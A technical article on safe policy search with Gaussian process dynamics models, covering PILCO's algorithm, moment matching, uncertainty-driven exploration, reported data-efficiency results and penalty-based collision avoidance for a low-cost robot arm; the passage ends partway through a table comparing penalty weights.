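# Safe policy search with Gaussian process models: PILCO, its safe variants and conditional-value-at-risk constraints

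## Learning to control a machine from few trials: the basic concepts

Safe policy search with Gaussian process models is a branch of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn to act by trial and error. It is used for machines, such as robots, on which trials are expensive or dangerous. The machine first learns a statistical model of how it responds to commands. It then uses the model's predictions to improve how it acts, giving less weight to predictions with wide error bars. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) showed that this could work with seconds of real experience, and later methods added explicit limits on danger.

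### A pendulum with forbidden angles

One example task is to swing a rigid pendulum upright with a motor and hold it there, while keeping it out of a certain band of angles, perhaps because something fragile stands in the way. *SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated version in which the forbidden band lies between 20 and 30 degrees. The band blocks one side of the circle, so the pendulum has to come up on the other.

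At each time step $t$, the pendulum has a state $x_t$, here its angle and angular velocity, and the controller applies an action $u_t$, the motor's torque. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns states into actions, and the machine learns its parameters. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions up to a final step $T$. One observed time step on the real system, or on the simulator standing in for it, counts as one sample.

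Two separate numbers grade each step. The task cost $c(x_t,u_t)$ is low near upright and higher elsewhere. The safety cost $l(x_t,u_t)$ grows with danger. In the pendulum of Cowen-Rivers and colleagues it starts 45 degrees outside the forbidden band on either side and rises linearly towards the middle, whereas a violation is a time step spent inside the band itself. A policy can therefore run up safety cost without a single violation. Over a trajectory the costs add up to

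$$C(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c(x_t,u_t), \qquad L(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t l(x_t,u_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later steps less weight.

### The constrained decision problem

One could fold danger into the task cost and minimise the sum, but then a fast enough swing-up might pay for a pass through the band. The alternative is to keep danger as a limit:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D[L(\tau)] \le \xi .$$

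Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories the policy might produce, $\xi$ is a threshold the user sets, and $D$ reduces an uncertain safety cost to one number.

The most common choice is the average. The resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) call the standard formulation of the field in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. But averages hide rare disasters. Suppose a policy stays out of the band in 95 trials out of 100 and spends ten steps inside it in each of the other five. It averages half a step per trial, so it meets a limit of one.

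The strictest constraints require the safety cost to stay below a threshold at every time step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it even once can wreck the hardware. Two other kinds of constraint are of intermediate strictness. Chance constraints require the system to respect its limits with at least a chosen probability, and conditional value-at-risk constraints limit the average cost over only the worst share of outcomes.

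A common way to solve such problems is to add the constraint to the objective, weighted by a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. The learner minimises $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]+\lambda\,(D[L(\tau)]-\xi)$, raising $\lambda$ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. Unlike a fixed penalty, $\lambda$ adjusts until the limit holds. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the method recovers the true constrained optimum only under certain conditions, such as convexity. Neural network policies for a swinging pendulum do not meet these conditions, so Cowen-Rivers and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ heuristically.

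### Learning with and without a model

Nobody has told the machine how the pendulum moves, so it cannot simply solve this problem on paper. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from the costs that real trials produce. Model-based policy search first fits a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state, or the change in state, from the current state and action. It then runs two loops:

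1. The outer loop applies the current policy to the real system, adds the new samples to the data and refits the dynamics model.
2. The inner loop improves the policy inside the model. It predicts what the policy would do, computes the cost and changes the parameters, many times over, without touching the real machine.

The second loop generates sequences of states and actions called model trajectories. Generating them takes computing time but causes no wear on the machine, and a simulated pendulum that enters the forbidden band does no damage.

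The saving in real samples can be large. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) used a physical soft robot arm to compare policies trained with a learned dynamics model against policies trained on real transitions alone. Both used the same model-free algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, and the version without a model fell behind. The paper also cites earlier model-free work that used 100,000 transitions on a comparable goal-reaching task. Theory also supports a saving, though a less dramatic one. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an analysis in which model-based methods need fewer samples by at least a factor of the state dimension, which would be two for our pendulum.

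Planning with a learned model can be too slow for real-time control. *RT-HCP* (2025) compared several learners on a real robot and found that PETS, a model-based method that plans its actions with an ensemble of neural networks, needed fewer samples than the model-free TD3 but took too long to compute each action. It failed at high-frequency control even though its predictions were accurate. Policy search largely avoids this problem because it does the heavy computation between trials, and the finished policy only has to turn a state into an action.

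### Model bias

A more serious problem is that the model may be wrong. After a few random trials, the pendulum has mostly hung near the bottom, and many different functions fit those samples equally well. These functions agree near the data but differ near the upright position. A learner that picks one of them and treats its predictions as fact suffers from what Deisenroth and Rasmussen call model bias. Away from the data, the predictions are more or less arbitrary, but nothing in them indicates this. Policy search makes the problem worse because it favors policies with low predicted cost, even when the prediction is low only because the model is wrong.

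Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested how much the model's uncertainty matters on a simulated cart-pole, a pendulum hinged to a moving cart. They ran their method as usual, then again using only the model's best guess and changing nothing else. The second version failed to learn. The initial data contained no states near the target, and far from the data the model defaults to predicting zero change in state. Without uncertainty, the method treated this default as a certain prediction that the pendulum would stay exactly as it was.

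A policy can therefore avoid the forbidden band in every model trajectory and still pass through it on the real machine.

### Gaussian process regression

The remedy is to keep all the plausible functions, weighted by how plausible they are. A Gaussian process (GP) does this. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the function values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) explain how to make predictions with a GP in the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*.

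Before seeing data, the user chooses a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel, which fixes how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. The usual kernel in this literature is the squared exponential. For a single input coordinate it is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ describes how far from zero the function is expected to be before any data arrive. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far the input must move before the function's value changes appreciably.

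Now suppose there are $n$ observations $y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_n^2$. Write $K$ for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, and $k_*$ for the vector of kernel values between those inputs and a new input $x_*$. The prediction for $f(x_*)$ is a Gaussian with mean and variance

$$\mu(x_*)=k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y,$$

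$$\sigma^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_* .$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observations, with nearby ones counting most. The variance is its value before any data minus the reduction due to the observations. Because $y$ appears only in the first formula, the error bars for a given kernel and noise level depend on *where* the data lie, not on the measured values.

For the pendulum, the input consists of the angle, angular velocity and torque. One GP predicts the change in angle and another predicts the change in angular velocity. Deisenroth and Rasmussen give every input coordinate its own length-scale.

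### One observation, worked through

The smallest possible case already has most of the behaviour that matters. Take one observation, $y=1$ at $x=0$, with $\ell=1$, $\sigma_f^2=1$ and $\sigma_n^2=0.1$. Then $K+\sigma_n^2=1.1$ and $k_*=\exp(-x_*^2/2)$, so

$$\mu(x_*)=\frac{e^{-x_*^2/2}}{1.1}, \qquad \sigma^2(x_*)=1-\frac{e^{-x_*^2}}{1.1}.$$

The last two columns of the table repeat the variance with other length-scales.

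| Input $x_*$ | Mean, $\ell=1$ | Variance, $\ell=1$ | Variance, $\ell=0.3$ | Variance, $\ell=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With $\ell=1$, the variance at $x=3$ returns to its value before the observation, and the mean returns to near zero. The mean alone would look like a confident prediction of zero, which is the failure in the cart-pole test. The variance shows that the model has no information at $x=3$.

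These figures describe model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about $f$ that more data can reduce. A prediction of a new noisy *measurement* must also include the system noise of 0.1, which no amount of data removes.

The other columns are worrying because their variances depend on a length-scale that someone had to choose. At $x=1$, the variance is 1.00, 0.67 or 0.19 depending on that choice. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the choice of kernel determines almost all of a GP's generalisation properties. These include out-of-sample uncertainty, the model's estimate of how reliable its predictions are away from its data.

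### Fitting the kernel, and what it costs

The usual way to choose $\ell$, $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ is to find the values under which the observed data were most probable. That means maximising the log marginal likelihood,

$$\log p(y\mid X)=-\tfrac12 y^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log|K+\sigma_n^2I|-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi ,$$

where $X$ stands for the observed inputs. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything.

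With a reasonable amount of data this works well. Rasmussen and Williams drew a data set from a GP with length-scale 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, then fitted it with two wrong length-scales. With $\ell$ fixed at 0.3, the noise estimate fell to 0.00005, and the model treated all the variation in the data as part of the function. With $\ell$ fixed at 3, the estimate rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the function's variation as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values.

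Choosing length-scales by marginal likelihood can be useless with very little data. In the one-point example $K$ is the single number 1 whatever the length-scale, so the log marginal likelihood is about −1.42 for all three columns of the table and gives no basis for choosing between a variance of 0.19 and one of 1.00. A handful of trials is much better than one point, but the same difficulty returns in regions the machine has never visited. The squared exponential kernel uses the same set of length-scales everywhere. If the real dynamics change more abruptly at some untried angle, say because of a mechanical stop, the error bars there can be too narrow, and the samples collected so far will not reveal it. The fitting problem is also non-convex, so a standard optimiser can settle on a poor local solution, as Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gaussian processes for dynamics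 learning in model predictive control*.

Computing time also limits how much data a GP can use. Working with the $n\times n$ matrix $K+\sigma_n^2I$ takes a number of operations proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight, and refitting the kernel repeats that work many times. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training examples from a robot arm and resorted to an approximation built on 4,096 of them. A learner that needs only a few hundred samples can use the exact formulas, which is one reason GPs suit this setting. Faster approximations exist, but some distort the error bars. Scampicchio and colleagues note that keeping a random subset of the data may overstate the uncertainty, while one way of multiplying together the predictions of several small GPs may understate it.

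### A safe policy and a safe learning process

"Safe" can describe the final policy or the machine's behaviour during training. A pendulum that crosses the forbidden band forty times during training but never afterwards has a safe final policy and an unsafe learning process. If the band contains a glass vase, safety during training is what matters, because the first crossing could break the vase. Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment, but many methods have a weaker goal.

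Safety throughout learning is much harder to guarantee, because the first trial takes place before there is any model. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues point out that methods with such guarantees generally need prior knowledge, such as a starting policy known to be safe or a bound on how sharply the dynamics can change. They avoid these assumptions and accept some violations during learning instead. Which approach is better depends on how harmful a violation would be and whether a safe starting policy is available.

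Using fewer real samples helps in either case, since each real time step is another chance to enter the band. But the better the pendulum avoids the forbidden angles, the less data the model gets about them, so its variance there stays close to the starting value, like the 1.00 at $x=3$. A learner that explores wherever its model is most uncertain will then head for those angles.

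## PILCO: optimising a policy inside an uncertain model, 2011 to 2015

PILCO ("probabilistic inference for learning control") has no separate rule for exploration. It looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost under its Gaussian process model, tries that policy once on the real system and refits the model. Even so, because of the way PILCO computes expected cost, its policies tend to steer the system towards uncertain states when it is far from the goal and away from them when it is close. Deisenroth and Rasmussen published the method in 2011. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) described it in more detail and tested several of its parts separately in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*.

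### The algorithm

PILCO fills in the two loops of model-based policy search as follows:

1. Draw the policy's parameters $\theta$ at random, send random actions to the machine and record what happens.
2. Fit one GP per state dimension to all the data collected so far.
3. Inside the model, predict the distribution of the state at every time step up to the horizon $T$ under the current policy.
4. Add up the expected costs, compute their gradient with respect to $\theta$ and change $\theta$ accordingly. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cost stops falling.
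5. Run the resulting policy once on the real system, add the new samples to the data and go back to step 2, until the machine has learned the task.

Each GP predicts the change in one state coordinate, $\Delta_t=x_{t+1}-x_t$, so far from the data the model predicts by default that a pendulum stays where it is. If the GPs learned the next state directly, the default prediction would be that the pendulum jumps to angle zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) still uses the same dynamics model.

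The user supplies the cost function, the form of the policy and the time step. In the simulated cart-pole of Deisenroth and colleagues, a trial lasted 2.5 seconds and the action could change every 0.1 seconds, so each trial added 25 samples. The only fact they used about the machine was the pendulum's length, which helped them choose the time step and the width of the cost function.

### Passing an uncertain state through the model

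Predicting one step ahead from a known state is easy, since the GP returns a Gaussian. The following step is harder to predict because its input is that Gaussian rather than a known state.

PILCO first passes this Gaussian through the policy. Even a deterministic policy produces a spread of actions when the state is uncertain. For swing-up tasks, the policy is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps placed around the state space. On the real cart-pole, 305 parameters set the positions, widths and heights of 50 bumps. Motors have limited force, so the 2015 version puts the sum through the function $\tfrac18(9\sin x+\sin 3x)$, which stays between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by the maximum force. Sines are convenient because their mean and variance under a Gaussian have exact formulas.

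The GP's input is the state and action together, $z_t=(x_t,u_t)$. PILCO approximates the distribution of $z_t$ by a Gaussian with mean $\tilde m$ and covariance $\tilde S$. The resulting distribution of the change $\Delta_t$ has no closed form and is generally not Gaussian, because the GP's mean function is nonlinear. However, the mean and covariance of $\Delta_t$ do have closed forms if the kernel is a squared exponential. PILCO computes them exactly and replaces the true distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, a method called moment matching.

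For state dimension $a$, let $\mu_a(z)$ and $\sigma_a^2(z)$ be the GP's mean and variance at a known input $z$. The mean of the predicted change is the GP mean averaged over the uncertain input:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_a]=\int \mu_a(z)\,\mathcal N(z\mid\tilde m,\tilde S)\,dz=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_{a,i}\,q_{a,i},\qquad \beta_a=(K_a+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y_a,$$

$$q_{a,i}=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sqrt{|\tilde S\Lambda_a^{-1}+I|}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(z_i-\tilde m)^\top(\tilde S+\Lambda_a)^{-1}(z_i-\tilde m)\right).$$

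Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th training input, $y_a$ holds the observed changes, and $\Lambda_a$ is the diagonal matrix of squared length-scales. The weights $\beta_a$ are the same as in ordinary GP regression. The number $q_{a,i}$ is the kernel value between the training input and the current input, averaged over the distribution of the current input. If $\tilde S=0$, it is the ordinary kernel value. Otherwise $\tilde S$ adds to the squared length-scales, which makes each training point's influence wider and flatter.

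The variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}[\Delta_a]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma_a^2(z)]}_{\text{expected GP variance}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_z[\mu_a(z)]}_{\text{variance of the GP mean}}.$$

The expected GP variance measures the model's uncertainty about the dynamics in the region where the machine might be. The variance of the GP mean would remain even if the dynamics were known perfectly, because the machine's state is still uncertain. For example, a pendulum that is almost upright falls in whichever direction it leans, so a small uncertainty about its angle becomes a large uncertainty about its motion.

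The Gaussian for the next state, with mean $m_{t+1}$ and covariance $S_{t+1}$, then follows from

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t],\qquad S_{t+1}=S_t+\operatorname{Cov}[\Delta_t]+\operatorname{Cov}[x_t,\Delta_t]+\operatorname{Cov}[\Delta_t,x_t].$$

The last two terms let good feedback reduce uncertainty. If the policy pushes the pendulum back whenever it leans too far, large angles go with negative changes, so these covariances are negative and the predicted spread shrinks. PILCO repeats the calculation for every step up to the horizon.

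### Moment matching compared with a cheaper approximation

The one-point example from the previous section illustrates the two parts of the variance. With a single observation at 0 and a length-scale of 1, the GP predicts a mean of 0.91 and a variance of 0.09 at a known input of 0. If the input is instead Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the predicted mean falls to 0.64. The expected GP variance is 0.48 and the variance of the GP mean is 0.06, so the total is 0.54, six times the variance at the known input. Most of the increase comes from the chance that the input lies away from the only data point.

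Linearisation takes less computation. It replaces the GP's mean function with its tangent at the centre of the input distribution and uses the GP variance at that one point. In the example, the tangent at 0 is flat, so linearisation returns a mean of 0.91 and a variance of 0.09, as though the input were certain.

Deisenroth and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated cart-pole and on a double pendulum, a two-link arm with a motor at each joint. They started PILCO from eight different sets of random data and policy parameters. After every policy search, they ran the new policy 20 times from different starting states and counted a run as a success if the tip was near its target for the last half-second.

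| Task | Success with moment matching | Success with linearisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | about 95%, after 15–20 s of experience | about 83% |
| Double-pendulum swing-up | about 95%, after about 50 s of experience | about 80% |

Linearisation was 5 to 10 times faster to compute than moment matching. It succeeded less often because it got stuck in poor local solutions, which Deisenroth and colleagues attribute largely to variances that were too small. An overconfident prediction at one step becomes the input to the next, so the problem often gets worse over the horizon. They used moment matching in all their later experiments.

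A single Gaussian can still describe the predicted states poorly. Early in learning, the double pendulum's predicted trajectories split into several groups, and one wide Gaussian had to cover them all. The problem shrank as learning went on, because the cost function penalises a wide spread around the target and the optimiser found policies that brought the trajectories together. The approximation therefore tends to improve with the policy, at least on tasks that PILCO learns.

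### Expected cost and its gradient

PILCO scores a policy by its expected cost over the horizon, with no discount:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}[c(x_t)] .$$

Each state distribution is Gaussian, so every term has a closed form if the cost function is simple enough, such as a polynomial or a sum of Gaussian functions.

The policy's parameters affect the cost at step $t$ only through the mean and covariance of the state at that step. The chain rule gives

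$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\sum_{t}\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[c(x_t)]}{\partial m_t}\frac{dm_t}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[c(x_t)]}{\partial S_t}\frac{dS_t}{d\theta}\right),$$

$$\frac{dm_t}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial m_{t-1}}\frac{dm_{t-1}}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial S_{t-1}}\frac{dS_{t-1}}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial\theta},$$

and a matching formula holds for $S_t$. The first two terms of the second line carry forward the effect of all earlier actions, and the last term is the direct effect of the latest action. PILCO computes these derivatives along with the predictions and hands them to a standard optimiser such as L-BFGS.

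Exact gradients let PILCO train policies with many parameters, including one with 1,816. Gradient estimates from sampled trajectories become noisier as the number of parameters grows, and Deisenroth and colleagues cite a practical limit of a few tens of parameters for the sampling-based policy search of the time. McAllister and Rasmussen's *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) adds that moment matching gives smoother gradients and fewer local optima than methods that follow sampled states.

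The optimisation problem is still not convex, so the result is only a local optimum. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that PILCO finds a way of doing the task but does not guarantee that it is the best one.

### Averaging over plausible models

PILCO's protection against model bias is that the expected cost averages over all the functions that the GP still allows.

Suppose the pendulum's dynamics could be any of ten equally likely functions. Policy A brings the pendulum upright under one of them, at a cost near 0 per step, and leaves it hanging under the other nine, at a cost near 1. Policy B gets it part of the way up under all ten, at a cost of 0.5. A learner that assumed the one function under which A works would choose A, and would have a nine in ten chance of failing on its next real trial. PILCO averages over all ten functions, which gives A a cost of about 0.9 and B a cost of 0.5,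 so it chooses B. A policy can only achieve a low average cost by working under many of the functions that are plausible given the data. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar explanation of why probabilistic models usually do better than deterministic ones in this kind of learning, which is that the optimiser can find more robust controllers and avoid over-exploiting the model's errors.

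The 2015 paper reports success rates for the cart-pole test in which PILCO ran without model uncertainty. The full method succeeded in 94.52% of runs, and the version that used only the GP's mean succeeded in 0%. Both versions propagated uncertainty about the starting state, so they differed only in whether they accounted for model uncertainty.

The result supports the argument about exploited errors only indirectly. According to Deisenroth and colleagues, the deterministic version's predicted trajectories ended up in essentially arbitrary places away from the target, where the gradient vanished. It did not find a policy that worked in the model and then failed in reality. PILCO clearly needs model uncertainty on this task, but the test does not separate the benefit of resisting model errors from the benefit of having a usable gradient.

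The averaging is also imperfect, because PILCO treats model error as fresh noise at every time step, which can understate it.

### Exploration from the shape of the cost

PILCO's usual cost function levels off far from the target. In the 2011 version it is

$$c(x)=1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{s^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the target and $s$ sets the width of the low-cost region. (The 2015 version has $2s^2$ in place of $s^2$.) The cost is 0 at the target and close to 1 everywhere far away.

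In one dimension, if the predicted state has its mean at distance $m$ from the target and has variance $v$, the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[c]=1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2v/s^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{s^2+2v}\right).$$

With $s=1$ this gives:

| Distance of the mean from the target | Variance 0 | Variance 1 | Variance 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

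At the target, more variance raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.42, but two units away it lowers the expected cost from 0.98 to 0.85. Far from the target, the cost is already near its maximum, so spreading the distribution out can add little to it, and doing so puts some probability near the target, where the cost is low. Differentiating the formula shows that extra variance lowers the expected cost as long as $v<m^2-s^2/2$. With a quadratic cost, extra variance always raises the expected cost, which is $m^2+v$.

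PILCO explores without an exploration term. Early in learning, most of the predicted variance comes from model uncertainty, so a policy that heads into poorly known states can have a lower expected cost than one that stays among familiar states far from the target. PILCO runs that policy on the real system and collects data in those states, which reduces both the model uncertainty and the advantage of returning to them. Close to the target, the best policies instead keep to states that the model can predict well.

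Far from the goal, PILCO favours policies with uncertain outcomes, which is a problem for safety. Suppose every trial so far has kept the pendulum near the bottom, so the model's variance inside the forbidden band is still high. A policy that swings the pendulum through the band then has a wide predicted distribution, part of which lies near upright, so its expected cost can be lower than that of a policy that stays among the well-known angles. The cost function depends only on the distance to the target, so it does not distinguish an unexplored region where motion is harmless from one that contains a glass vase. PILCO does become cautious near the target, but by then the pendulum may already have passed through the band.

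PILCO also explores less thoroughly than methods designed for exploration. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) classes it as "greedy exploitation", which always chooses the policy that looks best on average, and argues that this is not an efficient way to explore. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) agrees, but notes that greedy methods can reach optimal policies for some kinds of reward and dynamics.

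One reason for the criticism is that, under these formulas, uncertainty helps only if the predicted distribution spreads far enough to reach the target. If no predicted state comes near it, the expected cost is flat and the gradient is zero. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge this risk, though they report that PILCO solved the cart-pole task with a cost width of only a millionth of a metre. The 2015 paper suggests controlling exploration more directly by adding the standard deviation of the cost to the objective with a weight $\kappa$. Since PILCO minimises the objective, a negative $\kappa$ would favour uncertain outcomes and a positive one would discourage them.

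### How little data PILCO needed

| Task | System | State dimensions | Policy parameters | Trials | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Real | 4 | 305 | At most 10 | 17.5 s |
| Cart with double pendulum | Simulated | 6 | 1,816 | 20–30 | 60–90 s |
| Riding a unicycle | Simulated | 12 | 28 | About 20 | About 30 s |
| Stacking one foam block | Real | 3 | 16 | 10 | 50 s |

The real cart-pole had a 0.7 kg cart, a 0.325 kg pendulum and a motor that could push with up to 10 newtons. PILCO learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it in the middle of the track after 17.5 seconds of experience. Deisenroth and Rasmussen compared this with the interaction times in seven studies, published between 1999 and 2010, whose methods also learned from scratch. PILCO needed less than a tenth of the time reported in any of them. The comparison used published figures from different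 set-ups, but in at least two of the seven studies the task was only to balance the pole, without swinging it up first, so the differences did not all favour PILCO.

In the harder version of the task, the cart carries two pendulums joined end to end. PILCO learned a single policy to swing them up and balance them, whereas engineers commonly design a separate controller for each step.

The unicycle weighed about 35 kg and had two motors, one turning the wheel and the other a flywheel that kept it from tipping sideways. In 1,000 test runs the learned policy kept it upright about 93% of the time. Some starting positions were too extreme for the motors to recover from. Learning from little data did not prevent falls during training, though these are harmless in a simulator. The unicycle fell over quickly in the five random trials at the start, and the total training time was short partly because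 each trial ended when it hit the ground.

The block-stacking robot was a plastic arm that cost about $370 and had no sensors in its joints. Its movements were so imprecise that a tap on the base made the gripper swing about 2 cm in every direction. PILCO used the block's position, measured by a depth camera, and learned a separate policy for each of five blocks. Learning to build the whole tower took 230 seconds of experience, because all five policies shared the same initial random trial.

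Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues call PILCO the first algorithm to show remarkable data efficiency on several benchmark tasks, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still rates it the most impressive work on learning a real-world task without any prior data.

All these figures count time on the machine and leave out computing time, which was considerable. The computing time for one moment-matching step grows with the square of both the number of samples and the number of state dimensions. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximate GP once they had 300 samples. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) points out that the computation is also hard to split across processors, because each step needs the result of the one before. Its method, Black-DROPS, matched PILCO's data efficiency with an optimiser that needs no gradients and can use many processor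 cores. Computing time was still a problem in 2025. In *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Non-Linear Trajectory Optimization*, Cali', Giacomuzzo and colleagues (2025) cut it by up to 45.9% for a successor of PILCO that solves the simulated cart-pole in about four trials.

### Where the method stops working

The squared exponential kernel assumes that the dynamics are smooth everywhere. Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues (2020) rewrote PILCO in Python and added safety constraints. In *SafePILCO*, they warn that the smoothness assumption can fail when a machine makes contact with something or switches between modes of operation. A walking robot does this with every step. Changing the kernel is not a simple fix, because the moment-matching formulas depend on it.

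Even on a smooth system, the choice of kernel can affect how much data is needed. In *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021), Amadio, Dalla Libera and colleagues replaced moment matching with sampled trajectories, which work with any kernel, and ran 50 experiments on the same simulated cart-pole. On the second trial, 14% of the policies succeeded with the squared exponential kernel, compared with 70% with a kernel that included terms from the cart-pole's equations of motion. This improvement required knowledge of the physics, which PILCO was designed not to need.

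PILCO is also limited to episodic tasks, which have a fixed length and start from similar states each time. If the starting states vary widely, a single Gaussian cannot describe the states that follow, and the gradients become uninformative. Polymenakos and colleagues had this problem with a standard pendulum benchmark, where the pendulum can start at almost any angle. They had to change the benchmark so that the pendulum always started near the bottom.

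It is less clear how many dimensions PILCO can handle. Deisenroth and Rasmussen present the 12-dimensional unicycle as evidence that the method scales. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, however, consider methods that learn a dynamics model practical only for relatively small state and action spaces. The unicycle may be easier than its dimensions suggest, because the policy is linear and the machine only has to stay near upright, so the data can come from a small part of the state space. Polymenakos and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark in which PILCO solved only easy tasks and made no progress on a simulated swimming robot with eight state dimensions. Their own version learned to swim from 625 data points, but with a cost function they designed for the task. Results at this size seem to depend a good deal on how the user sets up the problem.

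The need for closed formulas also restricts the policy, whose output must have a computable mean and covariance when the state is Gaussian. This rules out most neural networks. PILCO assumes, too, that the state is fully observable. Polymenakos and colleagues found that a little measurement noise did no harm and could even make the computation more stable, but performance fell as the noise grew.

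PILCO requires a cost function that is known in advance and whose expected value is a differentiable function of the predicted mean and covariance. The user can add a penalty for unsafe states if it meets the same conditions, as Deisenroth and colleagues did for a robot arm working among obstacles.

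## From penalties to a safety check before each trial, 2011 to 2020

The block-stacking arm of the previous section began each trial above the tower, with little in its way. In a harder version of the task, the gripper began below the top of the tower, and moving directly to the target would have driven the block into it. Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Fox (2011), in *Learning to Control a Low-Cost Manipulator using Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, added penalties at the tower's position to PILCO's cost function. The arm then hit the tower much less often, but collisions still occurred.

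*Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2019) added a safety check before each trial. Its method, SafePen, uses the learned model to estimate the probability that a policy will stay within the safety limits for the whole trial. If the probability is too low, SafePen does not run the policy and searches for a safer one.

### Penalties around the tower

The cost function for the arm was

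$$c(x)=-c^{+}(x)+\sum_{j}\iota_j\,c_j^{-}(x).$$

The term $c^{+}$ is largest at the target. Each $c_j^{-}$ is a Gaussian-shaped bump centred on one block of the tower, and the weight $\iota_j$ sets how strongly the policy should avoid that block. Deisenroth and colleagues always used a weight of 1. PILCO could optimise this cost in the usual way. Because the target was right on top of the tower, the total cost was lowest slightly above the target.

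Penalties of this shape make a policy cautious when the model is uncertain. Suppose a bump has height 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mean predicted position is three units from its centre. The expected penalty is 0.01 if the position is certain and 0.16 if it has a variance of 3, so the policy has to keep a greater distance when its movement is less predictable. The effect is reversed at the centre of the bump, where the same variance lowers the expected penalty from 1 to 0.5. A policy that heads straight for an obstacle therefore receives a lower expected penalty if the model is unsure where it will end up.

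Deisenroth and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of five blocks, with and without penalties. They repeated the training four times with ten controlled trials each time, giving 200 trials per version. The arm collided with the tower in 75 trials (37.5%) without penalties and in 7 (3.5%) with them. These collisions all happened during training, so the penalties helped even while the model was poor.

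The final policies trained with penalties also placed the block successfully more often, in 70% to 97% of test runs (depending on the block), compared with 33% to 50% without penalties. Both sets of policies brought the block about equally close to its target, but those trained without penalties often struck the topmost block on the way. The penalties slowed learning slightly, with the first improvements coming one or two trials later.

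The 2015 paper by Deisenroth and colleagues describes this experiment as free of collisions even during training, but the original results include seven collisions. The 2011 paper says more cautiously that penalties can discourage collisions but not strictly exclude them.

### Why a fixed weight is fragile

A weight of 1 worked for the arm, but nothing about the method makes 1 the right value for another machine. Polymenakos and colleagues note in their *SafePILCO* paper that the user has to tune such penalties by hand to balance performance and safety. The best weight can also change as the model improves. Suppose the pendulum with the forbidden band has three policies to choose from:

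| Policy | Task cost | Expected penalty, good model | Expected penalty, poor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up quickly through the band | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Swing up slowly on the other side | 25 | 1 | 3 |
| Hang still | 40 | 0 | 0 |

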